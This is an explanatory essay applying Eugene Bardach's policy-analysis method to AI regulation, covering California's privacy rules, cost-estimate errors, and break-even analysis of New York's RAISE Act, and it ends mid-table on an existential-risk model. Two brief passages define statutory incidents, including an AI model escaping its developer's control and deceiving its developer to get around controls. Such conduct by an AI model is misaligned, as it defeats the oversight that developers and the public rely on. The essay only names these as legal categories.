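# Projecting the outcomes of AI policy: Eugene Bardach's hardest step and how to do it realistically

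## What Bardach asks the analyst to do

Policy analysis means comparing the courses of action open to a government and advising someone on which to take. Many students learn it from *A practical guide for policy analysis* (Bardach and Patashnik, 2024), a short handbook for beginning practitioners that grew out of Eugene Bardach's class handouts. Bardach, a political scientist, began teaching policy analysis workshops at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The book is now in its seventh edition, with Eric Patashnik of Brown University as co-author.

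Bardach's handbook is about public policy in general, but it is relevant to AI because anyone who votes for an AI rule is relying on a prediction of what the rule will do, and the handbook is about making such predictions carefully. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the policy researcher David Manheim recommended it to people planning policy research so they could learn what the field already understands before brainstorming new questions.

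Bardach calls his method the Eightfold Path. The analyst defines the problem, assembles some evidence, constructs the alternatives, selects the criteria, projects the outcomes, confronts the trade-offs, decides, and tells the story. Analysts rarely take these steps straight through in order. They go back, redefine the problem and start again.

### Why the fifth step is the hardest

A projection is a reasoned estimate of what will happen if a government adopts a given option. In *A Practical Guide for Policy Analysis* (4th ed.), Bardach (2012) asks the analyst to project, for each option, every outcome that interested parties might reasonably care about. He calls this "the hardest step in the Eightfold Path" and thinks that even veterans usually do it badly.

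Projecting outcomes is hard partly because policy concerns the future, and nobody has evidence about events that have not happened yet. It is also uncomfortable, because it requires realism and most people would rather be optimistic, especially about a proposal of their own that will affect other people's lives. A third difficulty is what Bardach calls "the 51–49 principle". In a policy dispute, an analyst who admits to being 51 percent sure gives opponents the other 49 percent to use against the proposal. So the analyst argues as if 51 percent were 100, and after a while may come to believe it.

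Treating a likely outcome as certain does more damage than it seems to, because policies usually need several things to go right. Suppose an AI rule works only if companies comply, the regulator has enough staff and the required safeguard reduces harm. If each of these is 51 percent likely, and they are independent, the chance of all three is about 13 percent. An analyst who has treated each one as certain will miss this, and cannot check the projection against the facts, which are still in the future. For this reason Bardach holds that the first difficulty makes the other two worse.

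Bardach reports that analysts often avoid this step and disguise the omission. His advice is to "do it". A story from a page earlier in the book fits well, though Bardach does not list the disguises. A student proposed a drug counseling service for an organization's employees, and Bardach objected that it looked too weak to make a dent in the problem. The student answered that the proposal was for an *effective* counseling service, but nothing in the plan made it more likely to be effective. An AI bill that requires "meaningful oversight" invites the same mistake, because an analyst can rely on the word "meaningful" instead of projecting what the oversight would achieve.

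### From a model to a projected outcome

In Bardach's logic of projection, the analyst projects an outcome by applying a causal model to facts about present conditions. A causal model is an account of what leads to what in some part of the world.

Suppose, for example, that a state orders AI developers to report serious malfunctions of their systems and expects 400 reports a year. The agency that receives them can be modeled as a production line on which each report takes an analyst two days. The relevant fact is that the agency employs two analysts, who each work about 220 days a year. Together they can read about 220 reports, leaving about 180 unread. With four analysts, the agency could read them all under the same rule.

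The production model leaves a lot out, so Bardach wants analysts to use several models. Many of Bardach's own are metaphors, such as a bureaucracy as an automaton running through fixed routines or as an arena where factions compete for influence, or politics as theater. An analyst looking at the reporting rule as politics would ask whether the legislature will still pay for four analysts in three years, a question the production model doesn't cover. Bardach understands why most social scientists look for the single best model, but real people live with the consequences of a policy, including those the best model omits. Bardach accepts that the result will be an inelegant collection of smaller analyses.

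Bardach also sets a lower bar for trusting a model than social scientists do. He asks only whether relying on it is likely to lead to better results than less disciplined guesswork. This seems right for someone who has to advise on a decision, because a legislator who waits for better data, as a researcher can, leaves the status quo in place in the meantime. But the lower bar also lets in weak models, and the 51–49 principle describes how people then treat slight confidence in a projection as certainty. Using several models gives some protection, but not if they all share the same wrong assumption.

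The rest of the fifth step consists of tools for handling the remaining uncertainty, including estimates of an effect's size, break-even analysis for effects that nobody can measure, and exercises to counter optimism. Bardach and Patashnik keep all of these in the seventh edition. They also move the choice of a base case, the future without the policy, from step six in the fourth edition to step five. This change is sensible because an analyst can only state an effect relative to a base case.

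### The outcomes matrix

The analyst collects the projections in an outcomes matrix, a table with policy options as rows, criteria as columns and a projected outcome in each cell. Bardach's example comes from four students who compared climate policies for a representative American city, "Anytown", in 2008 at the request of the environmental group ICLEI. In their base case, the city emits the equivalent of 5.5 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2050. The version below leaves out their ratings of operational and economic viability.

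| Policy | Cut in 2050 emissions | Cost per ton avoided | Political viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency retrofits, homes | 6.9% to 8.8% | −$130 to $5 | High |
| Efficiency retrofits, commercial buildings | 7.9% to 10.5% | −$132 to −$30 | High |
| Zero-energy-capable new homes | 4.1% to 5.6% | −$132 to −$25 | High |
| Zero-energy-capable new commercial buildings | 6.5% to 8.9% | −$120 to −$48 | High |
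| High-density residential development | 2.4% | −$1,333 to −$702 | Medium |
| Incentives for local solar power | 3.9% | $15 to $139 | High |
| $20 carbon tax | 11.3% | $20 | Low |
| $50 carbon tax | 20.6% | $50 | Low |

A negative cost means the policy saves money. The $50 carbon tax would remove about 1.1 million tons in 2050, against roughly 0.4 to 0.5 million for retrofitting homes, but the students rated its political prospects low. Dense development saves the most money per ton, though it cuts emissions the least. No option is best on every criterion, so whoever chooses has to trade one criterion against another.

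Bardach does not vouch for these figures, which the students drew from research that was sometimes contradictory. A reader can still add and compare them, because they are quantities measured against one base case. The four building mandates, for example, add up to a cut of 25 to 34 percent if their effects do not overlap, which is more than the $50 tax achieves. The viability column holds only ratings, which Bardach allows where an analyst cannot put a number on the outcome. The column label must still make clear what is at stake and which direction is better, since a plus sign under "Landlord/tenant relations" could mean more harmony or more power for tenants.

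In a footnote to the sixth step, Bardach warns that turning everything into scores and adding them up can mislead. The arithmetic is easy, but the scoring procedure is often arbitrary at some level. In the Anytown table, changing the scale for one criterion changes which option wins. If an analyst scores both criteria from 1 (low) to 3 (high), home retrofits get 3 for political viability and 2 for emission cuts, while the $50 tax gets 1 and 3, so retrofits win by 5 points to 4. If the analyst instead scores emission cuts out of 10, in proportion to the tonnage, retrofits get about 4 and the tax gets 10, so the tax wins by 11 to 7.

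### Two tools for comparing AI policies

In 2026 two research teams published tools that attach numbers to AI policies. At a glance their output looks like an outcomes matrix.

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) write that legislators have no standard way to compare the many AI bills in the United States. Their software scores a policy's text on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. It splits the text into 200-word passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also converts 31 short definitions, such as one for testing requirements, and measures how close each passage is to each definition. Each definition's score comes from the passage closest to it. The team then weights the definitions, giving testing 25 percent of the safety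 score and whistleblower protection 10 percent. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gets 61.41 out of 100 for safety and security and 52.89 for national security.

These numbers show what a policy is about. The software does not detect whether a provision promotes, restricts or exempts something, so a bill that excused developers from testing could score well on testing. Carvão and colleagues say they measure relevance and alignment, not effectiveness, and they report warnings from the experts they interviewed that a law's real impact depends on funding, enforcement and years of implementation. A legislator could use the tool to sort bills before the analysis starts, but it does not project their outcomes.

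Carvão and colleagues depart from the tradition of Bardach and Patashnik because, they argue, it assumes well-defined problems, stable causal models and identifiable alternatives, and AI changes too fast for those assumptions to hold. They are partly right, since a model of how companies respond to a rule may well go out of date within a year. But Bardach expects analysts to keep redefining the problem, and for futures in which nobody knows the probabilities, the handbook suggests looking for policies that do tolerably well across many scenarios. Unstable models are a reason to project a wider range of outcomes. Legislators still have to vote, and their votes will rest on some guess about effects, whether or not anyone has written it down.

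Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, come closer to a projection. They study three harms from generative AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For each harm they take three short stories, written by a language model and set about five years ahead. A model then rewrites each story as if a chosen set of measures were in force, for example that news publishers disclose their use of AI. Another step has a language model rate both versions, on five-point scales, for how severe the harm is and how many people it reaches. The drop in the ratings, with severity weighted at 0.65 and reach at 0.35, is the harm mitigation $M$. The authors themselves rated the cost $C$ of each measure from 1 to 3, with a 4 for anything unworkable, and members of the public rated how much they wanted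 it, $D$. After standardizing the parts, the team searches for the set of measures with the highest total:

$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D$$

This has the form of Bardach's fifth step, since it compares a future without the policy to a future with it. The weak point is the link between the two futures. Barnett and colleagues define the rewritten story as one in which the measures are in place and the harm is mitigated to some degree. This definition assumes some improvement, much like the student's "effective" counseling service. The improvement comes from a language model's rewriting of the story, not from a model of enforcement or company behavior. Barnett and colleagues say plainly that they capture *perceived* rather than actual harm reduction.

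Even perception is hard to measure here. In the larger of two sets of human ratings, agreement between raters averaged 0.07, which is close to none. In a separate test, the language model's severity scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.79, so the scores may be a fair guide to what a crowd would think of a story, which is still quite different from what a law would do.

The formula is also the kind of sum that Bardach's footnote warns about. With equal weights, the search typically recommends a single measure, and severity falls by 1.28 points. With all the weight on harm, it recommends 11 measures on average, including some that Barnett and colleagues had judged unworkable, and severity falls by 1.76 points. Nobody can say whether the extra 0.48 of a point is worth ten more measures, because nobody knows what it amounts to in manipulated voters or lost jobs. Barnett and colleagues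 present the dependence on weights as an advantage, since it forces users to state their priorities, and they offer the method as an early screen before proper evaluation. It could be useful for finding options worth a closer look, which is Bardach's third step.

### What governments require

Officials do a version of the fifth step when they write a *regulatory impact assessment*, a document that estimates a proposed rule's costs and benefits before the government adopts it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, recommends eight basic steps for these assessments, which overlap heavily with Bardach's. The OECD's steps include defining the problem, listing alternatives (including non-regulatory ones), setting out the benefits and costs of each, and planning how to monitor the rule afterward.

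California law requires part of this. State agencies must carry out a standardized assessment when they estimate that a regulation's economic impact will exceed $50 million, and the California Department of Finance reviews and comments on it, according to the department's *Major Regulations*. The California Department of General Services' *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment for Major Regulations* specifies that the $50 million can fall in any 12-month period up to a year after full implementation. Agencies must ignore offsetting gains when they calculate the impact, so a rule that costs $60 million and saves $200 million still needs an assessment. The state's regulation, as reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, requires the agency to identify all costs and benefits for each year and to describe the baseline against which it compared the alternatives.

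Federal practice is similar. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) says agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of a rule and of its alternatives, including not regulating. OIRA, the federal office that reviews regulations, uses a higher threshold than California's. Its *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) defines a rule as economically significant if its annual effect on the economy is $100 million or more, or if it would materially harm, say, jobs or public health. Agencies have gone back to 2003 instructions for cost-benefit analysis, after an order from the White House (2025) revoked a 2023 version.

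The law can require an agency to state a base case, consider alternatives and list costs and benefits, but it is much harder to require realism. The OECD ties the depth of the analysis to the importance of the rule and does not always expect a full quantitative comparison. None of its eight basic steps is to describe how the rule might fail, and the closest is to outline enforcement and a strategy for compliance.

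The California duty also applies only to regulations that agencies write, not to statutes, and the OECD merely says that governments should encourage parliaments to set up their own procedures. A state legislature can therefore pass a law on advanced AI models without a standardized assessment of its effects.

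## Estimating the size of an effect: California's rules on automated decisions

Bardach wants a projection to include a *magnitude estimate*, a number or range for the size of the effect. The analyst should predict, for example, that a program will prevent between 100 and 300 unwanted teenage pregnancies a year in this community over the next five years, not just that it will do a lot to reduce them. Such a range can turn out to be wrong, but a reader can compare it with the program's cost.

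The base case is a forecast, because conditions would change even if the government did nothing. If the analyst gets it wrong, the estimated effect will be wrong too. So Bardach also recommends *sensitivity analysis*, in which the analyst changes one assumption at a time to see which ones alter the conclusion.

An assessment from California shows how much can depend on the base case. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, proposed a large package of new rules. A business that used automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, would have to tell them in advance, let them opt out and explain on request how it had used the technology. Businesses would also have to write a risk assessment before handling personal information in risky ways, and many would need a yearly cybersecurity audit. The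 package was well over the state's $50 million threshold for a standardized impact assessment, so Behnke, Chang and colleagues prepared one for the agency (*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, 2024).

### Building up the cost

The cost of the risk assessments is easy to rebuild. After talking to people in industry, Behnke and colleagues put the extra work at 120 hours per firm. They took the average hourly wage of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, which is $56.40, and multiplied:

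$$120 \times \$56.40 = \$6{,}768 \text{ per firm}$$

They did not know how many firms the requirement would cover. The privacy law applied to 52,326 California businesses, so they tried a quarter, a half and all of them:

| Firms covered | First-year cost of risk assessments |
|---|---|
| 13,082 | $89 million |
| 26,163 | $177 million |
| 52,326 | $354 million |

Their main estimate was the average, $207 million. This is the kind of magnitude estimate Bardach asks for, and readers who disagree with an input can substitute their own. For instance, if lawyers did all the work, the cost per firm would be about $12,000.

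The estimate of 120 hours depends heavily on the base case. Behnke and colleagues note that a complete risk assessment usually takes several employees months to finish. But they argue that existing law already requires firms to weigh the benefits and harms of using personal data, so the new rule adds only the work of organizing and recording the information. If many firms ignore that duty, the rule will cost them far more than $6,768.

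For automated decisions, Behnke and colleagues assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on compliance for 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, this comes to between $21,874 and $32,810 per firm, and $835 million for all firms in the first year. Cybersecurity audits would cost the most, at $2.0 billion, and updates to older privacy rules would add $369 million. All the rules together would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of about $1 billion a year over ten years.

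The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group, hired the firm Capitol Matrix Consulting to review these figures. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, Genest and Williams (2024) concluded that the cost estimates were too low. They said Behnke and colleagues had counted only wages, although benefits and payroll taxes add 30 percent or more. They also said the estimates left out companies based in other states and the continuing cost of running a separate, non-automated process for people who opt out. The point about wages seems clearly right, and Genest and Williams estimate that correcting it adds over $1 billion. The other omissions could matter more, but Genest and Williams did not estimate their size.

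### An error in the base case

Behnke and colleagues put a dollar value on only one benefit, a reduction in cybercrime from the audits and risk assessments. They found no data for valuing the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, so their totals include the $835 million cost of those rules but none of their benefits. Assessing these rules calls for a different method, such as break-even analysis.

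To value the reduction in cybercrime, they first had to project how much Californians would lose to cybercrime without the rules. They took losses reported to the FBI from 2016 to 2023 for seven types of crime, calculated a yearly growth rate for each and extended the trend to 2036. Genest and Williams found errors in the growth rate calculations.

The largest category was business email compromise, in which criminals take over a company's email account to redirect payments. Reported losses grew about 4.6-fold between 2016 and 2023, an increase of 358 percent. Behnke and colleagues divided the 358 percent by eight years and got 44.77 percent a year. They then compounded this rate, so that each year's growth built on the year before. A rate meant for compounding has to come from a root instead. There are also only seven years of growth between 2016 and 2023, so the correct rate is

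$$4.58^{1/7} - 1 \approx 24.29\%$$

The Chamber opposed the rules and had a reason to look for mistakes, but this one is easy to confirm. Behnke and colleagues print their formula, and it does divide total growth by the number of years. The resulting rate also doesn't match their own data, because seven years of growth at 44.77 percent would have multiplied losses by 13, and losses rose only 4.6-fold.

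The difference compounds over the 13 years from 2023 to 2036. Losses from business email compromise grow 123-fold at the wrong rate and 17-fold at the right one. Losses from corporate data breaches grow 733-fold at the wrong rate of 66.11 percent a year and 30-fold at the right rate of 30.04 percent. Across all seven crimes, Behnke and colleagues projected reported losses of $105.2 billion in 2036, while Genest and Williams got $9.2 billion.

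Two more steps turn these losses into a benefit. Behnke and colleagues assumed that victims report only 20 percent of losses, so they multiplied by five. They also assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6 percent of the total:

$$\$105.2 \text{ billion} \times 5 \times 0.126 = \$66.3 \text{ billion}$$

$$\$9.2 \text{ billion} \times 5 \times 0.126 = \$5.8 \text{ billion}$$

Genest and Williams put the corrected benefit at $6.7 billion, but their inputs produce $5.8 billion. With either figure, about nine-tenths of the projected benefit in 2036 came from a mistake in the base case and did not depend on how well the rules would work.

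### Testing the other assumptions

The evidence for the other two numbers is thin. The 20 percent comes from an FBI finding about victims of Hive, a ransomware group. According to Genest and Williams, ransomware made up only about 1 percent of the losses in 2023. The 20 percent is also a share of victims rather than of dollars lost, and people may be more likely to report large losses than small ones.

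The 12.6 percent figure comes from an IBM survey, in which data breaches cost more at organizations seriously out of compliance with existing rules. These organizations may differ from others in many ways, and the survey did not test whether a new audit requirement prevents crime. Genest and Williams add that another study in the assessment's bibliography found no evidence that strong cybersecurity auditing led to fewer successful attacks.

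The table below shows how changing these assumptions affects the benefits. The alternative reduction of 3 percent is arbitrary and serves only as a test.

| Assumptions | 2036, original growth | 2036, corrected growth | Ten years, original growth | Ten years, corrected growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses × 5, reduction of 12.6% | $66.3 billion | $5.8 billion | $186 billion | about $25 billion |
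| Reported losses only, 12.6% | $13.3 billion | $1.2 billion | $37 billion | about $5 billion |
| Losses × 5, reduction of 3% | $15.8 billion | $1.4 billion | $44 billion | about $6 billion |
| Reported losses only, 3% | $3.2 billion | $0.3 billion | $9 billion | about $1 billion |

The last column is a reconstruction based on email compromise and data breaches, which make up nearly all the projected losses. Starting values for them of about $410 million and $75 million in 2023 reproduce both the $105.2 billion and the ten-year benefit of $186 billion. With the same starting values, the corrected rates give about $25 billion.

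The package would cost $9.7 billion over the same ten years. With the original growth rates, the benefits would still be several times the cost if an analyst changed either assumption, so neither would seem to need more research. With the corrected rates, the benefits exceed the cost only when both assumptions hold. The growth error made it hard to see how much the conclusion depended on a ransomware statistic and an IBM survey.

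Behnke and colleagues also used different numbers of firms for costs and benefits. They averaged the costs of risk assessments and automated decisions over the three coverage scenarios, which amounts to counting about 30,500 firms. Their estimate of $66.3 billion in benefits for 2036 assumes that all 52,326 firms benefit. If only the 25,167 firms subject to audits did, the estimate would be about $32 billion.

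Even a correctly calculated trend may be a poor base case. With unreported crime included, the original projection implies yearly losses of more than $500 billion by 2036, which Genest and Williams compare to the output of California's entire business and professional services sector. Companies facing losses that large would spend heavily on security whether or not the state required it. The corrected projection is less extreme, but it still assumes that losses grow by about a quarter every year while firms do nothing new. The trend also begins in 2016, four years before California's privacy law took effect, so part of it comes from a period with weaker rules. Both problems probably make the estimate of the remaining benefit too high, though nobody has estimated by how much.

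Genest and Williams make another objection that doesn't depend on any growth rate. When Behnke and colleagues estimate the cost of risk assessments, they assume that firms already do most of what the rule requires. When they estimate the benefits, they credit the same risk assessments and the audits with preventing an eighth of the losses. A little paperwork could prevent a lot of crime, for example by bringing a known weakness to an executive's attention, and Behnke and colleagues quote industry experts who think audits work this way, but this claim about behavior needs its own evidence.

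### What the state did with the criticism

The California Department of Finance (2024) had reviewed the assessment in September 2024, before the Chamber's critique. It generally agreed with the method but found several results hard to believe. The assessment described a $6 billion gain in state tax revenue as 0.3 percent, which implied total revenue of about $2 trillion. The gain was actually 2 to 3 percent of revenue. The assessment also projected that investment across the state would be nearly 36 percent higher by 2036. The department asked for an explanation of that figure and for the industries that would lose jobs.

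The growth rates probably explain the strange investment figure, but the department did not mention them. Behnke and colleagues fed the cybercrime savings into a model of the whole state economy, and they attribute the recovery in investment to those savings. A reviewer can often trace an implausible result back to the input responsible, but the department only asked for a justification.

Genest and Williams dated their memo November 1, 2024. Three weeks later, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) repeated the $66.3 billion estimate and called it conservative. The Chamber's news service, CalChamber (2025), publicized the critique again in February, while the agency could still revise the rules.

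The California Privacy Protection Agency revised the rules, narrowing the definition of automated decision-making to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment and applying the requirements only to significant decisions. In its final statement of reasons, the agency estimated that 10 percent of businesses, or 5,233 firms, would have to comply with those requirements. It based the estimate on its "knowledge and expertise". The ten-year cost of the whole package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, and audits made up 71 percent of the new total.

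Part of the reduction comes from a new base case rather than lighter rules. In 2024, the agency assumed that an audit would cost 30 percent less for firms that already used a recognized security framework. It then extended that assumption to every firm, reasoning that existing law already requires reasonable security and so all of them should be using a framework. If they are, audits will find fewer weaknesses, and the benefits should shrink too.

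Instead, the projected benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion. The agency attributes this to benefits that keep growing once the audits are fully in place. But the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* shows that the ten-year period also moved, from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037. At the uncorrected growth rates, dropping 2027 and adding 2037 raises the total by roughly $100 billion, enough to account for the whole increase. The economic update in the final statement does not discuss the growth-rate criticism, and its figures show that the agency did not correct the error. It projects benefits of $111 billion in 2037, while the corrected rates would give about $7 billion.

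The official form also compares the final rules with two alternatives:

| Option | Benefits over ten years | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Final rules | $282 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Less stringent alternative | $60.1 billion | $7.8 billion |
| More stringent alternative | $186 billion | $19.6 billion |

According to this table, the final rules cost less than the lenient option and bring more benefit than the strict one. This is probably because the agency updated only the first row, since $186 billion is the benefit it claimed for its own proposal in 2024. Bardach's outcomes matrix works only if every row uses the same base case and years, and these rows apparently do not. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments* page.

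### Are official cost estimates too low?

Critics of AI regulation often argue that governments underestimate its cost. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, tried to test this in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours their company would need to comply with two of the California rules and a proposed federal rule that would have made developers of advanced AI report to the Commerce Department.

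| Task | Official hours per firm | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessment, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| California automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 280 | Claude 1,140; Grok 380 |

Rinehart concludes that the models consistently predicted much higher costs. Claude's estimates and Grok's estimates for California were much higher, but ChatGPT's first-year figures are close to the official ones or below them. The comparison may also mix two base cases. The official 120 hours cover only the work that the new rule adds to existing law, and a model playing a compliance officer could easily have estimated all the compliance work, including what existing law already required. Nobody had measured the true number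 of hours, so the test can show that the estimates differ but not which is right.

Rinehart's dollar totals also don't match his inputs. He uses the official numbers to put the ten-year cost of California's risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion. Those numbers are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each of the next nine, for a total of $0.5 billion to $0.8 billion. Discounting future costs, as Rinehart does, would lower the total further. The agency later estimated $621 million for a slightly lighter version of the rule. Rinehart's total for automated decisions, $18 billion to $28 billion, is also about nine times what its inputs support. As of July 2026, the article still had no correction.

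Better evidence comes from retrospective studies, which compare forecasts with what happened. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson examined 28 rules, mostly on the environment and workplace safety. Forecasters had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated the cost of only 3. Their estimates of the cost per unit, such as per ton of pollution removed, were too high about as often as too low. The total estimates were too high largely because the rules led to less change than expected, either because some firms didn't comply or because the base case was wrong. In such cases the benefits were probably smaller than forecast too.

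This record gives reason to doubt that governments routinely underestimate compliance costs, but it may not apply to AI. A factory can often meet a pollution limit with cheaper equipment than regulators expected, whereas much of the cost of a privacy rule comes from staff time and products that companies decide not to offer.

The closest precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018. In 2012 the European Commission forecast that replacing a patchwork of national laws would save businesses about €2.3 billion a year in administrative costs. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) later found that the law drove about a third of the apps on Google's store out of the market and that the arrival of new ones fell by half. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández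 and colleagues, 2024) found that European firms cut the data they stored by 26 percent relative to similar American firms. Both results are compatible with the Commission's figure, because administrative costs could have fallen while apps disappeared. Some of those apps may also have been harmful to privacy. But the Commission's headline figure left out an effect that turned out to be large, which supports Genest and Williams's complaint that multiplying hours by wages misses how businesses respond.

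Forecasts of benefits have a worse record in the areas where researchers have checked them. Bent Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester, in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), found that forecasts for public investment projects overstated the ratio of benefits to costs by 50 to 200 percent on average, depending on the type of project. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) compares 24 models of carbon pricing with studies of its actual effects, and 21 of the models were more optimistic than three of those studies. Roads and carbon taxes differ from AI rules, but the California assessment erred in the same direction and by much more. Correcting only the growth rates cuts its estimate of ten-year benefits by a factor of about seven, while adding 30 percent to wages would raise its estimate of first-year costs by less than a third.

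## Deciding when the benefits cannot be measured

California's assessment put no dollar value on the benefits of the rules on automated decisions. Laws against AI catastrophes are even harder to assess, because the events they aim to prevent are rare and mostly unprecedented. For such cases Bardach recommends *break-even analysis*. The analyst works out the smallest effect that would justify a policy's cost, then asks whether an effect of that size is plausible.

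Bardach's example is a youth-guidance program that costs $1 million and aims to reduce the number of juveniles behind bars. Nobody knows how well it will work. The analyst takes four steps:

1. Find the threshold. Bardach would accept no less than a 15 percent fall in incarceration for $1 million. This is a value judgment, and other people may set the figure higher or lower.
2. Name the processes that could produce such a fall. When guidance works, it gives about half the young people better choices in life and makes the threat of punishment more real to about a quarter. For the remaining quarter, Bardach's imagined analyst is "just crossing our fingers".
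3. Judge how likely these processes are to reach 15 percent, especially by looking at what similar programs have achieved.
4. Estimate the chance of failure and ask whether its political and other costs would be tolerable.

The method saves work when the answer is clear. If similar programs had cut incarceration by 20 to 30 percent, the analyst could recommend this one without knowing where in that range its effect would fall. Bardach warns that the second and third steps are usually the weakest because they depend on a theory of cause and effect.

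### The threshold for New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is meant to prevent rare, severe harm from the most advanced AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment, which became law in March 2026, brought the act into line with SB 53, California's law on the same subject. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York opened its registration portal for developers in November 2026. Fines under the act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

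The amended text is in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than $10^{26}$ computing operations to train a model. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a kind the act lists, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

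The only compliance estimate comes from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), which again used language models to guess the hours. The guesses range from 1,070 to 2,810 hours per company in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. If ten companies paid $200 an hour, the first year would cost them $2.1 million to $5.6 million in total. The estimate covers the bill before the amendment, when it still required regular outside audits, and leaves out the state's own spending and any delay to new products.

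The threshold for a law like this is a simple ratio:

$$\text{required yearly fall in the probability of harm} = \frac{\text{yearly cost}}{\text{loss avoided}}$$

Suppose the law costs $50 million a year, far more than Rinehart's hours imply. The table shows how much the law would have to reduce the probability of harm for each size of loss. The last row values each of about 340 million American lives at $10 million, a standard figure in US safety policy.

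| Loss avoided | Required yearly fall | Equivalent to preventing one such event every |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 percentage points | 20 years |
| $10 billion | 0.5 points | 200 years |
| $100 billion | 0.05 points | 2,000 years |
| $3,400 trillion | 0.0000015 points | 68 million years |

The base case matters here too, because a law cannot reduce a probability below zero. If the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster is 2 percent, a law that cost $50 million would fail the test even if it eliminated the danger. If the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is 1 percent, a law with the same cost would have to reduce that chance by only a twentieth to pass.

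The last row shows the weakness of the method. If the assumed loss is large enough, the method can justify almost any cost, and no analyst can tell an effect of one in 68 million from no effect. If the law slowed down careful developers and so raised the chance of extinction by the same amount, the harm would cancel the benefit. The argument therefore has to rest on whether the duties would prevent harm, rather than on the size of the loss.

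### Would the duties prevent harm?

The RAISE Act could work by making companies keep their promises. Alex Bores, the assembly member who wrote it, argues that it removes the economic incentive to cut corners or abandon a safety plan. But the legislature acknowledges in its findings that the major developers already publish such plans voluntarily, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* makes a similar point about SB 53. The benefit then comes from companies that would otherwise have broken or weakened their plans. The companies also write the plans themselves, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

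Incident reports could help the state respond to a danger before it grows, but three of the four kinds of critical safety incident defined in the act require that someone has already suffered harm. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So the reports would mostly help prevent a second disaster. Other developers might also learn of a problem late, because the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law and the state does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2028.

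Rinehart doubts that rules for models can do much about weapons. In this view, the real danger is access to precursor materials, and safety training does little to stop people determined to misuse a model. Companies are already turning to outside filters and real-time monitoring instead. The objection is reasonable against a law that relies on making the model itself safe, but it is weaker against the amended act, which lets developers choose their safeguards and requires them to explain the choice.

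New York's base case also includes California's law, SB 53. A company that complies with SB 53 already does most of what the RAISE Act requires, so the RAISE Act adds little cost and little protection. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan name a shorter deadline for reporting incidents as one of the remaining differences. An analyst should ask how much harm the shorter deadline and a second state office would prevent, and should not credit New York with the effect of both laws. It seems possible that the two laws together would remove a twentieth of a 1 percent risk, but doubtful that what New York adds would do so alone.

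The act's failure looks tolerable. If it prevented nothing, companies would have wasted some staff time, and the legislature could repeal it. It would be worse if officials put off stronger measures because they believed they had dealt with the risk.

### Jones's model of existential risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks how much of its income a society should give up to lower the chance that AI causes human extinction. People in the model can consume their income or spend part of it on reducing a danger that arrives once, at the end of a period. Jones solves the model for a baseline set of assumptions and then for 10 million random combinations.

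| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without any spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

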